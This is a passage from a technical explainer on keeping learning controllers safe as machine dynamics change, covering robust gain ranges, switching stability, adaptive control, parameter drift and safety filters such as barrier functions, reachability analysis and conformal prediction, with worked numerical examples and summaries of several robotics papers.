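A push weaker than 0.3 can leave the tilt above 1, and one stronger than 2.1 can send it below −1. The same v has to work for the weakest actuator, which requires v ≥ 0.3/b(min), and for the strongest, which requires v ≤ 2.1/b(max). Such a v exists only if b(max) is at most seven times b(min).

The range from 0.5 to 1 passes, because any v from 0.6 to 2.1 works. The range from 0.1 to 1 fails, because the weakest actuator needs a v of at least 3 and the strongest allows at most 2.1. This limit applies to every policy that chooses its command from the current tilt alone, so neither training nor a larger neural network can remove it.

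When the range passes, the policy u = −k·x is enough. If b is between 0.5 and 1 and k is between 0.6 and 2.1, the factor 1.2 − b·k stays between −0.9 and 0.9, so a tilt within the limits leads to a next tilt of at most 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. This holds for each step separately, so b can change within that range at every step without warning. A controller designed this way therefore keeps the tilt within the limits even after the repair that made the learned gain of 2.4 unstable.

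Performance gets worse as the range widens. The table fixes the largest b at 1 and lists, for each range, the single gain with the smallest worst-case factor.

| Largest b ÷ smallest b | Best gain | Worst factor (size) | Largest tilt that disturbances of 0.1 can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.92 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 2.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.98 | 5.50 |

For the range from 0.5 to 1, a single gain makes the average squared tilt at either end 19 per cent higher than a gain chosen for that end would. At a ratio of 10, a single gain still stabilises every machine in the range, but small disturbances can push the tilt far outside the limits. At a ratio of 11 or more, no single gain stabilises them all.

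The guarantee requires no data from after the change, but designers have to set the range from their knowledge of the hardware. If a technician connects a motor backwards, b becomes negative and falls outside any range of positive values. If b changes slowly enough, a controller can also use recent data to narrow the range as it runs, as some safety filters do.

### Stable at every instant, unstable over time

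The actuator example hides a danger because its state is a single number. Suppose instead that the state consists of two numbers, p and q, and that the controlled machine has two modes with the matrices

A = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and B = [[0, 0], [2, 0]].

In mode A, the next p is twice the current q and the next q is zero. In mode B, the next q is twice the current p and the next p is zero. Either mode on its own brings any state to zero in two steps. But if the machine starts at p = 0, q = 1 and alternates between the modes, beginning with A, the state becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0). It grows by a factor of 4 every two steps and exceeds 1,000 after ten steps.

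Testing the two modes separately would reveal no fault in either. The switching may come from the machine, for example when a part sticks and releases, or from a learning algorithm, which replaces one controlled system with another each time it changes a gain. Checking each gain on its own therefore does not rule out this kind of growth.

One remedy is a common Lyapunov function. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like function of the state that falls along every trajectory of a stable system. If the same function falls in every mode, the system is stable whatever the order and timing of the switches. If a number c replaces the 2 in both matrices, whether such a function exists depends on c. For c = 0.9, the function p² + q² falls by at least 19 per cent at every step in both modes. For c = 1 or more, no common function exists, because alternating between the modes never shrinks the state,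 although each mode alone still brings it to zero in two steps. In the actuator example with no disturbance, x² is a common Lyapunov function for every b in the permitted range.

The other cure is a minimum dwell time, which requires the system to stay in each mode long enough for the state to shrink before the next switch. Two steps are enough for the matrices above. Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, derive a sufficient dwell time for linear systems in general. Each mode has its own Lyapunov function xᵀPx, where P is a matrix. Let C be the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of P, which limits how far the squared size of the state can grow while the function falls. Let η be the smallest fraction by which the function falls at each step, leaving noise aside. The required number of steps is

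τ = ln[C(current mode) × C(next mode) / α] / [−ln(1 − η)].

The expected squared size of the state at the end of the stay is then at most α times its value at the start, plus a constant for noise. With the simplest cost function, the two matrices above have C = 5 and η = 0.2. For α = 0.5, the formula requires 18 steps, but two are enough.

Chekan and colleagues also treat the case where the dynamics of each mode are unknown. Their algorithm estimates each mode from the data collected in it and computes the gain and the dwell time from a confidence region around the estimate. Until a mode has enough data, the algorithm uses a gain the engineer knows to be stabilising. It also adds random variation to the commands so that the data stay informative.

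Their bound on expected regret relative to a controller that knows every mode has two main parts. One grows with the number of switches to the power 3/4, so 16 times as many switches make it only 8 times as large. The other is proportional to the number of switches into a mode where some states cost more to correct than in the previous mode.

The guarantee requires the dynamics of each mode to stay fixed and the engineer to supply a close initial estimate for each. The algorithm must also control when each switch happens, and the next mode must be known in advance. A robot arm that changes between a few tools could meet these conditions, since it can wait before picking up the next one. An actuator failure doesn't meet them, because it can happen before the dwell time expires. Gradual wear also breaks the assumption of fixed dynamics, because the machine's behavior in a mode will have changed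 by the time it returns to that mode.

### A learner restricted to certified controllers

A common Lyapunov function can also protect a machine from its own learning algorithm. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, apply this idea to a simulated quadcopter that flies to a point and hovers. The learner does not command the motors directly. Every tenth of a second it picks one of 81 feedback controllers, all of which share one matrix P satisfying

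A(i)ᵀP + P·A(i) ≤ −Q, for every controller i.

A(i) describes how the tracking error evolves under controller i, and Q is a matrix that sets how fast the Lyapunov function must fall. The paper proves that, for a smooth enough reference path, a set of small tracking errors is invariant no matter which controllers the learner picks or in what order. This includes random choices, so the learner can explore during training without a separate safety check.

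In an earlier paper on the same task, *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, several of the same researchers (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) gave each controller its own matrix P. They claimed safety for any sequence of controllers but proved only that each one is stable when used alone. The matrices A and B show why this is not enough. In the paper's simulations, a policy that picked controllers at random switched 987 times on average in a ten-second flight, and none of its 40 flights ended unsafely. Those controllers therefore tolerated rapid switching, although the proof does not explain why.

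The later paper tests what the shared matrix adds by comparing the certified library with a second library of 81 controllers whose gains are more widely spread. Each controller in the second library was stable on its own, but the same computation found no common P. Under ideal conditions, a learner using the second library was as safe as one using the certified library. When sensor readings arrived 60 milliseconds late, the learner using the second library stayed safe in 2 per cent of flights, compared with 100 per cent for the certified library. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, no policy was safe.

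The certificate does not cover delays, so this result does not confirm the theorem. The second library also contained faster-reacting controllers, which usually tolerate less delay, and that alone might explain much of the difference.

Even with its choice of controllers restricted, the learner reduced the average hovering error to 10.9 millimetres, about 18 per cent below the 13.3 millimetres of a fixed controller from the middle of the library.

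The proof's main weakness for a machine that drifts is that it assumes an exact model and motors that never reach their limits. It covers changes that the learner makes to the controller but not changes in the quadcopter. When the researchers altered the simulated quadcopter's mass, inertia and motor effectiveness, every flight stayed safe, but the learner reached its target on time in only 22.5 per cent of them.

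A guarantee that covers both kinds of change would need one Lyapunov function that decreases for every controller in the library on every machine in the range. The actuator example meets this condition. Any gain from 0.6 to 2.1 keeps the tilt within its limits for any b from 0.5 to 1, so a learner could change the gain at every step while b changes. On the worn machine, it could choose 2.1, which performs almost as well as the best gain.

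### Adjusting the gain as the machine runs

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces adaptive control to aircraft autopilots of the 1950s, when engineers found that fixed gains worked only in a small part of an aircraft's operating range. An early method, the MIT rule, moved each parameter in the direction that reduced the squared tracking error. It could destabilise the aircraft when the adjustment lagged too far behind the measured error. During the 1960s, researchers began to derive the adjustment from a Lyapunov function instead.

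The resulting method, model-reference adaptive control, adjusts the gains until the machine responds like a reference model that the engineer has chosen. Its proof is short for a machine with one state. In continuous time, let

rate of change of x = a·x + b·u, with u = −k·x.

The controller knows neither a nor b, only that b is positive. The engineer wants the tilt to decay at a rate m. Some gain k* would achieve this, because a − b·k* = −m has a solution, but the controller cannot compute it. It uses the rule

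rate of change of k = γ·x²,

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. Now consider the function

V = x² + (b/γ)·(k − k*)².

The first term changes at the rate 2(a − b·k)·x² and the second at the rate 2b·(k − k*)·x². When these are added, the terms containing k cancel, leaving 2(a − b·k*)·x², which equals −2m·x². V therefore never rises, so the tilt and the gain stay bounded, and the tilt decays to zero. If the machine must follow a moving reference, the same argument works with the tracking error e, and the rule becomes γ·e·x.

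The rule uses no estimate of a, b or k*, but it depends on the sign of b. If a technician connects the motor backwards, b becomes negative, and the rule raises the gain when it should lower it.

The proof assumes that a and b are constant. A sudden change in either one moves k* and makes V jump, after which V falls again. Since x² can never exceed V, the level V jumps to bounds the tilt after the change. If the machine was upright when the change happened, the bound is √(b/γ) times the distance between k and the new k*. With b = γ = 1 and a gain that is suddenly 1.5 too low, the tilt could reach 1.5, beyond the earlier limit of 1. The theorem guarantees that the machine recovers, but not that it stays within its limits in the meantime. Quadrupling γ halves the bound on the tilt, but faster adaptation makes any delay in the real machine more dangerous.

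Gradual drift weakens the result further, because k* keeps moving. Annaswamy and Fradkov treat changing parameters as a perturbation, alongside disturbances and unmodeled dynamics. The aim is then to keep errors within a bound proportional to the size of the perturbation, which requires either informative commands or changes to the adaptation rule.

For sudden changes, Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a method that keeps several models of the machine at once. The controller switches to the model with the smallest prediction error and then fine-tunes that model. This can be much faster than adjusting a single model from its old values, but it again requires making the switching safe.

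Adaptation cannot restore force that the actuator has lost. Suppose the tilt again follows x(next) = 1.2x + b·u + w, and the command u must stay between −1 and 1. Without disturbances, the motor can reduce the tilt only while 0.2·|x| is less than b. The tilt must therefore be below 5 for a new actuator (b = 1) and below 2.5 for one at half strength (b = 0.5), whatever the gain.

### Why a controller can perform well without learning the machine

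V includes the error in the gain, but V's rate of change depends only on the tilt. Adaptation stops once the tilt is zero, whether or not the gain has reached k*. Annaswamy and Fradkov regard this as useful because a controller can work before it has learned the true parameters. But nothing then keeps the parameters where they are.

Suppose a controller estimates both a and b in x(next) = a·x + b·u, where the true values are a = 1.2 and b = 1, and it has been using a gain of 1. In all its records, the tilt shrinks to a fifth of its previous size at each step, because 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. But a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 fit the records equally well, since 0.3 − 0.1 is also 0.2. If the controller settled on this second pair, it would compute the cancelling gain a/b = 3, which would multiply the machine's actual tilt by 1.2 − 3 = −1.8 at each step.

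The condition that prevents this is persistent excitation. For the two signals x and u, it requires a window length T and a number α > 0 such that

sum of (c1·x + c2·u)² over any T steps ≥ α

for every pair of weights with c1² + c2² = 1. Under the policy u = −x the condition fails, because equal weights make every term zero. If the commands vary independently of the tilt, x and u no longer move together, and the records can separate a from b. When there is no noise, persistent excitation guarantees that the estimates converge to the true values.

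But the variation disturbs the machine. Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control theorist, called the problem dual control in 1960, because each command has to both steer the system and probe it. Reinforcement learning has the same conflict between exploration and exploitation.

Without excitation, a system can work well for a long time and then fail briefly. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe Anderson's 1985 example, in which disturbances slowly move the estimates while the output looks normal. When the factor gets close to −1, the output begins to oscillate. The oscillation supplies the missing information, so the estimates readjust and the output settles until the estimates drift again. Engineers call these episodes bursting. A test between two bursts would not reveal the fault.

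### Parameter drift and its remedies

Disturbances can also push a gain steadily in one direction. The rule γ·x² never lowers the gain, so any lasting disturbance keeps raising it. With the new actuator (b = 1), a starting gain of 1.2 and the rule applied in steps as k(next) = k + x², a constant disturbance of 0.1 holds the tilt near 0.1/(k − 0.2). This tilt is small and shrinks as the gain rises, so performance seems to improve. But after about 230 steps, the gain passes 2.2, the upper end of the stable range. The machine soon begins to swing, and larger swings raise the gain faster.

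The proof assumes no disturbance and a machine that responds continuously, so it does not rule out this failure. A machine that acts in steps has an upper limit on its gain that the differential equation lacks. Rohrs and colleagues made this kind of weakness widely known in the 1980s. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, they found that the standard adaptation rules were not robust to bounded disturbances and unmodelled dynamics, and in their numerical simulations the parameters drifted and the system became unstable.

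Engineers have several remedies, each with a drawback. A dead zone stops the adaptation while the error is small enough to come from disturbances alone. In the example, changing the gain only when the tilt exceeds 0.1 stops the drift at 1.2. The engineer has to know the size of the disturbances, because a larger constant push would restart the drift. The controller also does not adapt to any change in the machine that leaves the tilt inside the zone.

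A dead zone does not protect against the repair. On the worn machine, with b = 0.5, a constant push of 0.1 produces a tilt of 0.25 at the original gain, so the rule raises the gain until the tilt returns to 0.1, which happens at a gain of 2.4. When a technician then installs a new actuator, the factor becomes −1.2, the tilt grows, and the rule raises the gain further. The adaptive rule, though proven, fails in the same way as the learning algorithm at the start.

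Another remedy, leakage, continually pulls the gain towards zero, much as regularisation in machine learning keeps a model's weights small. The rule becomes k(next) = k + x² − σ·k. With σ = 0.0083, the constant push of 0.1 holds the gain at 1.2 instead of driving it upwards. But if the push stops, the gain shrinks below 0.2 and the machine starts to tip, which raises the gain again. The gain eventually settles at 0.2, the edge of the stable range, and a tilt of about 0.04 remains, whereas without leakage the tilt would have vanished.

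Projection keeps the parameters inside a set that the engineer chooses in advance. If b always lies between 0.5 and 1, the engineer can confine the gain to the range from 0.6 to 2.1. The robust calculation guarantees that the tilt stays within its limits, however the adaptation changes the gain within that range. The gain can still drift to 2.1 and stay there, even though it performs poorly at that value on a new machine. Projection also requires a known range, an assumption that adaptive control was meant to relax. With several state variables, the permitted gains must also share a Lyapunov function, because the adaptation may move among them quickly.

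The standard rule can also stay unchanged if the commands are informative enough. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, all signals remain bounded if the level of excitation exceeds a constant times the largest disturbance. For a machine with one state and a reference model that decays at rate m, that constant is 1/m. A steady disturbance d would shift the reference model by d/m, so the operator has to move the machine deliberately by more than the disturbances would. That may be acceptable for an aircraft at high altitude but not for a machine that already operates close to its limits.

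### Learned networks and a flight test

Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic closed-loop guarantee for policies from model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of the dynamics. Combining a neural network with an adaptive controller can give a learned system a stability proof, but only if the adaptation is simple enough. The usual design writes the unknown part of the dynamics as

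θ1·φ1(x) + θ2·φ2(x) + … + θn·φn(x).

The earlier layers of the network, which compute the functions φ, stay fixed while the machine runs, and the controller adapts only the weights θ in the last layer. Since these weights enter the equation linearly, the unknown terms in the Lyapunov argument still cancel. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that very few methods adapt the earlier layers too, because convergence is then very hard to prove.

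Fixing the earlier layers limits which changes the controller can follow. If wear produces a force that some combination of the φ functions can match, the last layer can learn to compensate for it. Any part of the force they cannot match acts as a disturbance and can cause the same parameter drift as before. A network trained on data from many worn machines might supply better functions, but a new kind of fault could still produce a force they cannot match.

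Learn-to-Fly, a system that models an aircraft's dynamics during flight and updates the control laws to match, has been tested on hardware. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes a flight in which engineers made a remotely piloted aircraft less stable in roll by feeding its roll rate back to the inboard flaps. They wanted roll disturbances to double every 0.5 seconds but achieved only neutral stability, in which disturbances neither grow nor die away. The pilot took off in the normal configuration and, at test altitude, handed control to the autopilot with the destabilising feedback switched on.

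The aircraft made large tracking errors at first. The oscillations then died down for a time as the system updated its control laws with better models. Both times the engineers engaged the feedback, the aircraft rolled from side to side a few times and then navigated as expected. The human pilot also tried to fly the destabilised aircraft. He kept it stable on his first attempt, but with large roll oscillations. On the second, he had better control but found the aircraft difficult to fly.

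Learn-to-Fly adapts a model of the aircraft rather than a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so the flight is only indirect evidence about learned policies. The aircraft made large errors before it recovered, as the Lyapunov argument allows. It was high enough to survive those errors, and the pilot could restore the stable configuration, as he did before landing.

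## Safety filters that follow the changing system

The test aircraft survived its errors because it was flying high. A machine with less room to recover needs protection from the first step. A safety filter provides this by using a model of the machine to check every command from the learning algorithm before it reaches the motor. If the model shows that the command is safe, the filter passes it on. Otherwise, the filter substitutes another command, usually the nearest one that passes the check.

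The worn actuator has b = 0.5, disturbances lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and the tilt must stay between −1 and 1. At a tilt of 0.6, a learner exploring at random proposes u = 0.5, which pushes the wrong way and could raise the tilt to 1.07. The filter substitutes 0.36, the largest command that keeps the next tilt at or below 1 for every disturbance in the permitted range, so training can continue even while the policy is poor.

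When a safety filter changes the learner's proposed command, the training records must contain the command the motor received. Otherwise, the learner will attribute the result to its own proposal. The filter also prevents the learner from breaking limits during training, so the learner may never learn to avoid them unless the reward penalises each intervention. If it doesn't, the filter has to stay in place after training.

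### Three ways to check a command

A control barrier function B(x) is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. Ohnishi, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Barrier-Certified Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Brushbot Navigation*, use the condition

B(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × B(present state), with 0 < η ≤ 1.

In each step the machine may use up at most a fraction η of its remaining margin. For the actuator, the margin B could be 1 − |x|. With η = 1, the condition only keeps the next tilt within the limits, as in the example above. With η = 0.5, a machine at a tilt of 0.6 may go no further than 0.8, so the filter would change the proposed 0.5 to −0.04. If the machine is already outside the safe set, the same condition requires it to move back towards the edge.

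Finding a valid barrier function B is the hard part. A function that measures only the distance to a wall does not work for a vehicle whose motor controls its acceleration, because the vehicle can be moving too fast to stop in the distance left. A high-order barrier function adds a condition on speed. In its simplest form, it limits the closing speed to a constant times the distance. With a constant of 3 per second, a vehicle one metre from the wall may approach at no more than 3 metres per second. The brakes must be strong enough to keep the vehicle within this limit all the way to the wall.

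Reachability analysis computes the safe set instead of requiring the engineer to guess a function. Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, let l(x) be a function that is negative inside a danger zone, and define

V(x) = min{ l(x), the largest V(next state) that any command can achieve }.

V(x) is the closest the system comes to the danger zone from state x under the best possible control. While V is above a small positive margin, the filter passes any command. Below the margin, the filter replaces the command with the one that keeps V highest. Calculating V involves dividing the state space into a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Shih and colleagues cite a computation that took three days for four variables, and call exact computation intractable for more than five.

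A predictive filter avoids the grid by searching for a plan at each step. The plan begins with the learner's command and ends in a set of states where a simple backup controller can hold the machine indefinitely. Every state along the way must stay within the limits under every permitted disturbance. If the search succeeds, the filter applies the learner's command and stores the rest of the plan. If it fails, the filter applies the next command from its most recently stored plan.

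### Thirty-two steps without information

All three checks use a model, and under drift the model's margin of error grows between measurements. Suppose that the data put the actuator strength at b = 0.5 ± 0.05, and that an engineer knows it changes by at most 0.01 per step. After n steps without new information, b could be anywhere from 0.45 − 0.01n to 0.55 + 0.01n. A controller can keep the tilt within its limits only while the largest possible b is at most seven times the smallest, so the certificate lasts as long as

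0.55 + 0.01n ≤ 7 × (0.45 − 0.01n),

which gives n ≤ 32.5.

| Steps without information | Possible b | Largest ÷ smallest | Permitted push at a tilt of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 1.2 | 0.67 to 3.82 |
| 16 | 0.29 to 0.71 | 2.4 | 1.03 to 2.96 |
| 32 | 0.13 to 0.87 | 6.7 | 2.31 to 2.41 |
| 33 | 0.12 to 0.88 | 7.3 | None |

The actuator may not have changed during this time. Restricting the system to a smaller set does not make the certificate last longer, because the disturbances take up a larger share of a smaller interval. To keep the tilt between −0.5 and 0.5, the ratio must stay below five, and the certificate for that interval expires after 28 steps.

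The filter needs a measurement of b to renew the certificate. A single step gives the estimate (x(next) − 1.2x)/u, with an error of up to 0.1/|u|, so larger commands give more precise estimates and a command of zero gives no information. But at any tilt between −0.75 and 0.75, the machine stays within its limits for one more step with the motor off. A learner rewarded for saving energy may therefore leave the motor off whenever it can, while the certificate runs out.

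A command of 1 from the upright position determines b to within 0.1. If the disturbance in that step is zero and b is still 0.5, the new range runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and lasts another 27 steps. The command also tilts the machine by about 0.5. A gentler command of 0.2 determines b only to within 0.5, which is of little use. Waiting makes the problem worse, because the filter has to limit its test commands too. From the upright position, it can permit a command of up to 1.64 at the start, but only 1.03 after 32 steps. Persistent excitation would prevent the wait, but it would disturb the machine all the time.

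The proof behind this calculation holds while the system changes, as long as the limit of 0.01 per step is correct. A predictive filter can use the same range, but its plan must allow for all the drift that could occur before the plan ends. A ten-step plan made at the start must work for every b between 0.35 and 0.65 by its last step, and the backup controller must handle any drift after that.

### Barrier functions with an unknown parameter

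Adaptive barrier functions work from an estimate that the controller corrects as the machine runs, much as model-reference adaptive control does. For a machine with one state, let

rate of change of x = θ·φ(x) + u,

where φ is a known function and θ an unknown constant. Let θ̂ be the estimate of θ, and let B′ be the slope of the barrier function. The controller updates the estimate at the rate −γ·B′·φ. Now subtract the estimation error from the barrier function:

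H = B − (θ − θ̂)²/(2γ).

The terms containing the unknown θ cancel in the rate of change of H, leaving B′·(θ̂·φ + u), which the controller can compute. A plain adaptive barrier function uses no bound on the estimation error, so the controller cannot determine how much of B is real margin. It therefore has to keep the rate of change of H at or above zero, which stops the machine from moving towards its limit even when the limit is far away.

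The robust adaptive version assumes that the error never exceeds a known bound E. The filter then requires

B′·(θ̂·φ + u) ≥ −κ·[B − E²/(2γ)],

where κ is a positive constant. If B starts above E²/(2γ), then H stays positive and so does B. With E = 0.5 and γ = 1, the filter has to keep a margin of 0.125. Raising γ to 10 reduces the margin to 0.0125 but makes the estimate react ten times as strongly to the same data.

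Both proofs assume that the unknown θ is fixed. If θ changes at a rate of up to r, H can fall by an extra E·r/γ per unit of time, which the condition above does not account for. An engineer who knows r could adjust the condition to account for it, but the guarantee would then again require a known limit on drift.

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) showed a weakness of robust adaptive filters in simulations of a robot that had to stay outside a sphere while an unknown force acted on it. When the force always pulled towards the centre or always pushed away from it, a carefully tuned filter prevented all collisions. When the force alternated between the two, the robot spent 42.5 per cent of the time inside the sphere with the same type of filter.

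### Recovery after a breach

Ohnishi and colleagues accept that an unforeseen change can push a machine out of its safe set, and they prove instead that it comes back. Their filter applies the barrier condition to the learned model with a small extra margin. After each step, the learning rule moves the model's parameters closer to every set of values that would have predicted that step correctly. If only b is unknown in the actuator example, their simulation rule becomes

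new estimate = old estimate + λ × (x(next) − 1.2x − old estimate × u)/u.

With the paper's setting of λ = 0.6 and no disturbances, the error in the estimate of b shrinks by 60 per cent in every step in which the motor acts. After a repair that raises b from 0.5 to 1, the estimate rises to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97 over three such steps.

By the theorem, the state and the estimate together are stable around the set of safe states and correct parameters. They return to that set if every step taken outside it reveals an error in the model. One assumption is that a command satisfying the barrier condition always exists for the current estimate. Another is that one set of parameter values fits all the data, so the machine has to stay the same after the change. Ohnishi and colleagues leave continually changing machines to future work.

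The recovery test used a simulated 27-gram quadrotor that had to stay within 3 metres of its starting height. After 20 seconds of random commands, the simulation was changed so that each command produced five times as much thrust. The quadrotor returned to the safe region and its model converged. With a Gaussian process as the model, it approached the safe region more slowly, and no theorem guaranteed that it would get there. A recovery guarantee is useful when the boundary is a line on a laboratory floor that the machine can cross without damage, but it offers little when the boundary is a wall.

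### Updating a reachable set

The direct way to follow a change is to recompute the whole reachable set. Fisac and colleagues (2019) use a Gaussian process to estimate a range of disturbances from data, then compute the safe set for the worst disturbance in that range. Since a new set takes time to compute, their filter also checks the model while the machine runs. If the measured disturbances do not fit the predicted range, the filter intervenes earlier, while the system is further from the edge of the safe set. The guarantee covers disturbances that vary during operation if they stay within the range. If a change takes them outside it, the system is unprotected until the check detects the change.

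Shih and colleagues criticise the method for needing a new reachability computation online, which limits it to systems with few state variables. They also note that it assumes the disturbance does not depend on the command. A worn actuator breaks this assumption, because the missing force is proportional to the command.

Their own framework replaces the grid with simulation. Before the robot starts, reinforcement learning trains a safety policy for many possible values of its masses, inertias and centres of mass. During operation, the filter simulates this policy from the current state, using a range of parameter values that fit the data so far. If the simulated robot stays far enough from danger, the filter does not restrict the task policy. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over. A simulation that stays safe shows that the robot has at least one way to avoid the danger, so a mediocre safety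 policy makes the filter intervene early instead of allowing states the robot cannot escape. This holds only for the simulated parameter values and up to the simulation's time horizon.

In simulation, the filter avoided obstacles more reliably than one whose safe set was based on the nominal parameters. The tests used a quadrotor with eight state variables and a three-jointed arm with six, and the improvement was larger on the arm. The framework assumes the parameters are unknown but fixed. As the estimates become more precise, the range of simulated parameter values narrows, so a mass that changes later may fall outside it.

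### Margins from recent errors

An engineer who cannot supply a limit on drift can take the margin from the model's own errors. Conformal prediction sorts the last t prediction errors and uses the q-th smallest as the margin for the next one, where

q = (t + 1)·(1 − δ), rounded up.

The next error stays within the margin with probability at least 1 − δ if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have occurred is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to take any rank among the t + 1 errors made up of itself and the t earlier ones. With 100 earlier errors and δ = 0.02, the margin is the 99th smallest of them. With fewer than 49 earlier errors, no finite margin gives the guarantee.

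Drift breaks exchangeability because the newest errors tend to be the largest. If wear makes each error larger than all those before it, a margin based on past errors will always be too small to cover the next one.

The adaptive form, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, corrects the margin after each step. It replaces the fixed δ in the formula with a working rate that starts at δ and follows the rule

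new rate = old rate + r·(δ − miss),

where miss is 1 if the last error exceeded its margin and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the rate and so widens the next margin. At a rate of zero or below, the margin is infinite and cannot miss. At a rate of 1 or above, there is no margin, and every prediction counts as a miss. The rate therefore never leaves the range from −r to 1 + r. Its total movement over T steps equals r times the difference between δT and the number of misses, so

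|share of misses − δ| ≤ (1 − δ + r)/(r·T).

With δ = 0.02 and r = 0.01, the share of misses must lie between about 1 and 3 per cent over 10,000 steps, but could be as high as 12 per cent over 1,000 steps. The bound holds for any sequence of errors and, unlike every other guarantee discussed so far, requires no assumption about drift.

But the bound limits only the long-run share of misses, not when they occur. Suppose the air gets steadily calmer for 2,400 steps, so that each error is smaller than the last. With no misses, the working rate climbs from 0.02 to 0.50, and the margin shrinks to the median of past errors. Then a fault makes the errors jump and keep growing. The method can miss 52 times in a row before the margin becomes infinite. The share of misses over all 2,452 steps is 2.1 per cent, close to the target, but if the controller acts 100 times a second, every miss falls within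 about half a second. A filter cannot use the infinite margin that follows, because no command can pass the check.

### A learned disturbance model in strong wind

Pan and colleagues combine a barrier function with a learned model and conformal prediction. They write the dynamics as a known model plus an unknown disturbance d(x), which a small neural network learns while the robot moves. The filter computes commands 100 times a second, updates its margin for the network's error ten times a second, and installs a newly trained network twice a second. It chooses the command that is closest to the desired one while still satisfying a high-order barrier condition for the worst disturbance within the margin. Conformal prediction gives recent errors more weight, so the margin follows current conditions. However, changes in the last few hundredths of a second do not yet appear in those errors.

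The true disturbance is not directly measurable, so Pan and colleagues offer two margins. An approximate one estimates the disturbance from the difference between successive measured states. The other comes with a theorem. If the error in the predicted state stays below q with probability at least 1 − α/2, then with probability at least 1 − α

error in the disturbance ≤ L/2 + (K + 2)·q.

Here K is the Lipschitz constant of the network, and L limits how fast the gap between the true and estimated disturbance can change along the trajectory. With L = 2, K = 1 and q = 0.05, the margin is 1.15, and it would still be 1 if the predictions were perfect.

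The theorem's drawback was visible in the simulation with the alternating force. The desired path was a circle of radius 2 metres inside a sphere of radius 3 metres, so the best a safe robot could do was follow the sphere's surface closely. The table gives averages over ten trials.

| Filter | Time inside the sphere | Average distance from its surface |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, without a learned model | 0% | 1.59 m |
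| Robust adaptive, tuned | 42.5% | 0.28 m |
| Neural Barriers, approximate margin | 0% | 0.36 m |
| Neural Barriers, margin from the theorem | 0% | 2.62 m |

The filter with the proven margin kept the robot further from the obstacle than the filter that used no learning. The approximate margin performed much better, but it was designed to contain the true disturbance only 60 per cent of the time, and in the tests with online learning it did so 57 to 67 per cent of the time. The robot still never collided, which can happen because an error outside the margin need not point towards the obstacle and the barrier condition takes effect well before contact.

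The flights used the approximate margin with a target of 90 per cent. A 38-gram quadrotor flew a figure of eight around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second and had to stay at least one metre from the centre of each. Robust adaptive filters broke the limit about 53 per cent of the time. Neural Barriers with online learning broke it 0.4 per cent of the time when it had 20 seconds of data before its first training run, and 1.4 per cent with four seconds. The robust filter without learning broke it only 0.06 per cent of the time, but stayed 0.27 metres from the boundary on average, compared with 0.16 metres for the better online version. Learning therefore brought the quadrotor closer to the efficient path but made violations more frequent, though in the better version they were only about half a centimetre deep.

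Pan and colleagues claim safety at all times under disturbances that change with time, but their proof bounds the change in the disturbance by the change in the robot's state. When a gust hits a hovering drone, the force changes before the state does, so the proof would also need a limit on how fast the disturbance can change over time. The probability applies to each moment separately, not to a whole flight. The theorem also does not cover a weakening motor, because it assumes the disturbance depends only on the state, while the motor's missing force depends on the command.

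### Adaptive Shielding

Before the robot starts work, the remaining method learns how the dynamics vary. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) consider robots that have no sensors for mass, friction, damping, inertia or gravity, which differ from one episode to the next.

Their filter, which they call a shield, predicts the next state with a function encoder. This is a set of neural networks g1 to gk whose weighted sum gives the prediction:

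predicted next state = c1·g1(x, u) + … + ck·gk(x, u).

The networks learn from 1,000 recorded episodes of 1,000 steps each and then stay fixed. During operation, the filter fits only the weights c to recent transitions by least squares, which takes little computation. For the actuator, the two functions x and u would be enough, with weights 1.2 and b. The policy also receives the weights as inputs, so it can act differently on a slippery floor without retraining.

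If the robot is far from every obstacle, its command goes straight to the motors. Otherwise the filter draws several candidate commands from the policy, predicts the result of each, and computes

score = predicted clearance − 2·L·M,

where M is the margin from adaptive conformal prediction and L the Lipschitz constant of the clearance. The factor of 2 allows for one error in the robot's predicted position and another in the obstacle's. With L = 1 and a predicted clearance of 0.30, a margin of 0.10 leaves a score of 0.10 and the command passes. A margin of 0.20 gives −0.10, and it fails. The filter picks at random among the highest-scoring commands that pass. If none passes, it applies the candidate with the highest score anyway.

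Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

δ + ε·(1 − δ),

where ε is the long-run share of steps at which no safe command is available. If δ is 0.02 and the filter finds no safe command in 1 per cent of steps, the bound is about 3 per cent. The proof assumes that each prediction error stays within its margin with probability at least 1 − δ at every step. Adaptive conformal prediction guarantees only the long-run share of misses, so the theorem needs more than the method supplies. The hidden parameters must also stay fixed within each episode. The proof thus covers a robot that changes between episodes, but not one that changes while it is running. For the first 100 steps of an episode the filter collects errors and applies no margin.

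The tests used Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to a goal, presses buttons, pushes an object or follows a circle without entering forbidden areas. The base algorithm, RCPO, subtracts a penalty for expected cost from the reward. Kwon and colleagues added the filter and a second training penalty that steers the policy away from actions with high long-term cost. The table shows the percentage of steps with a violation when the parameters were within the training range.

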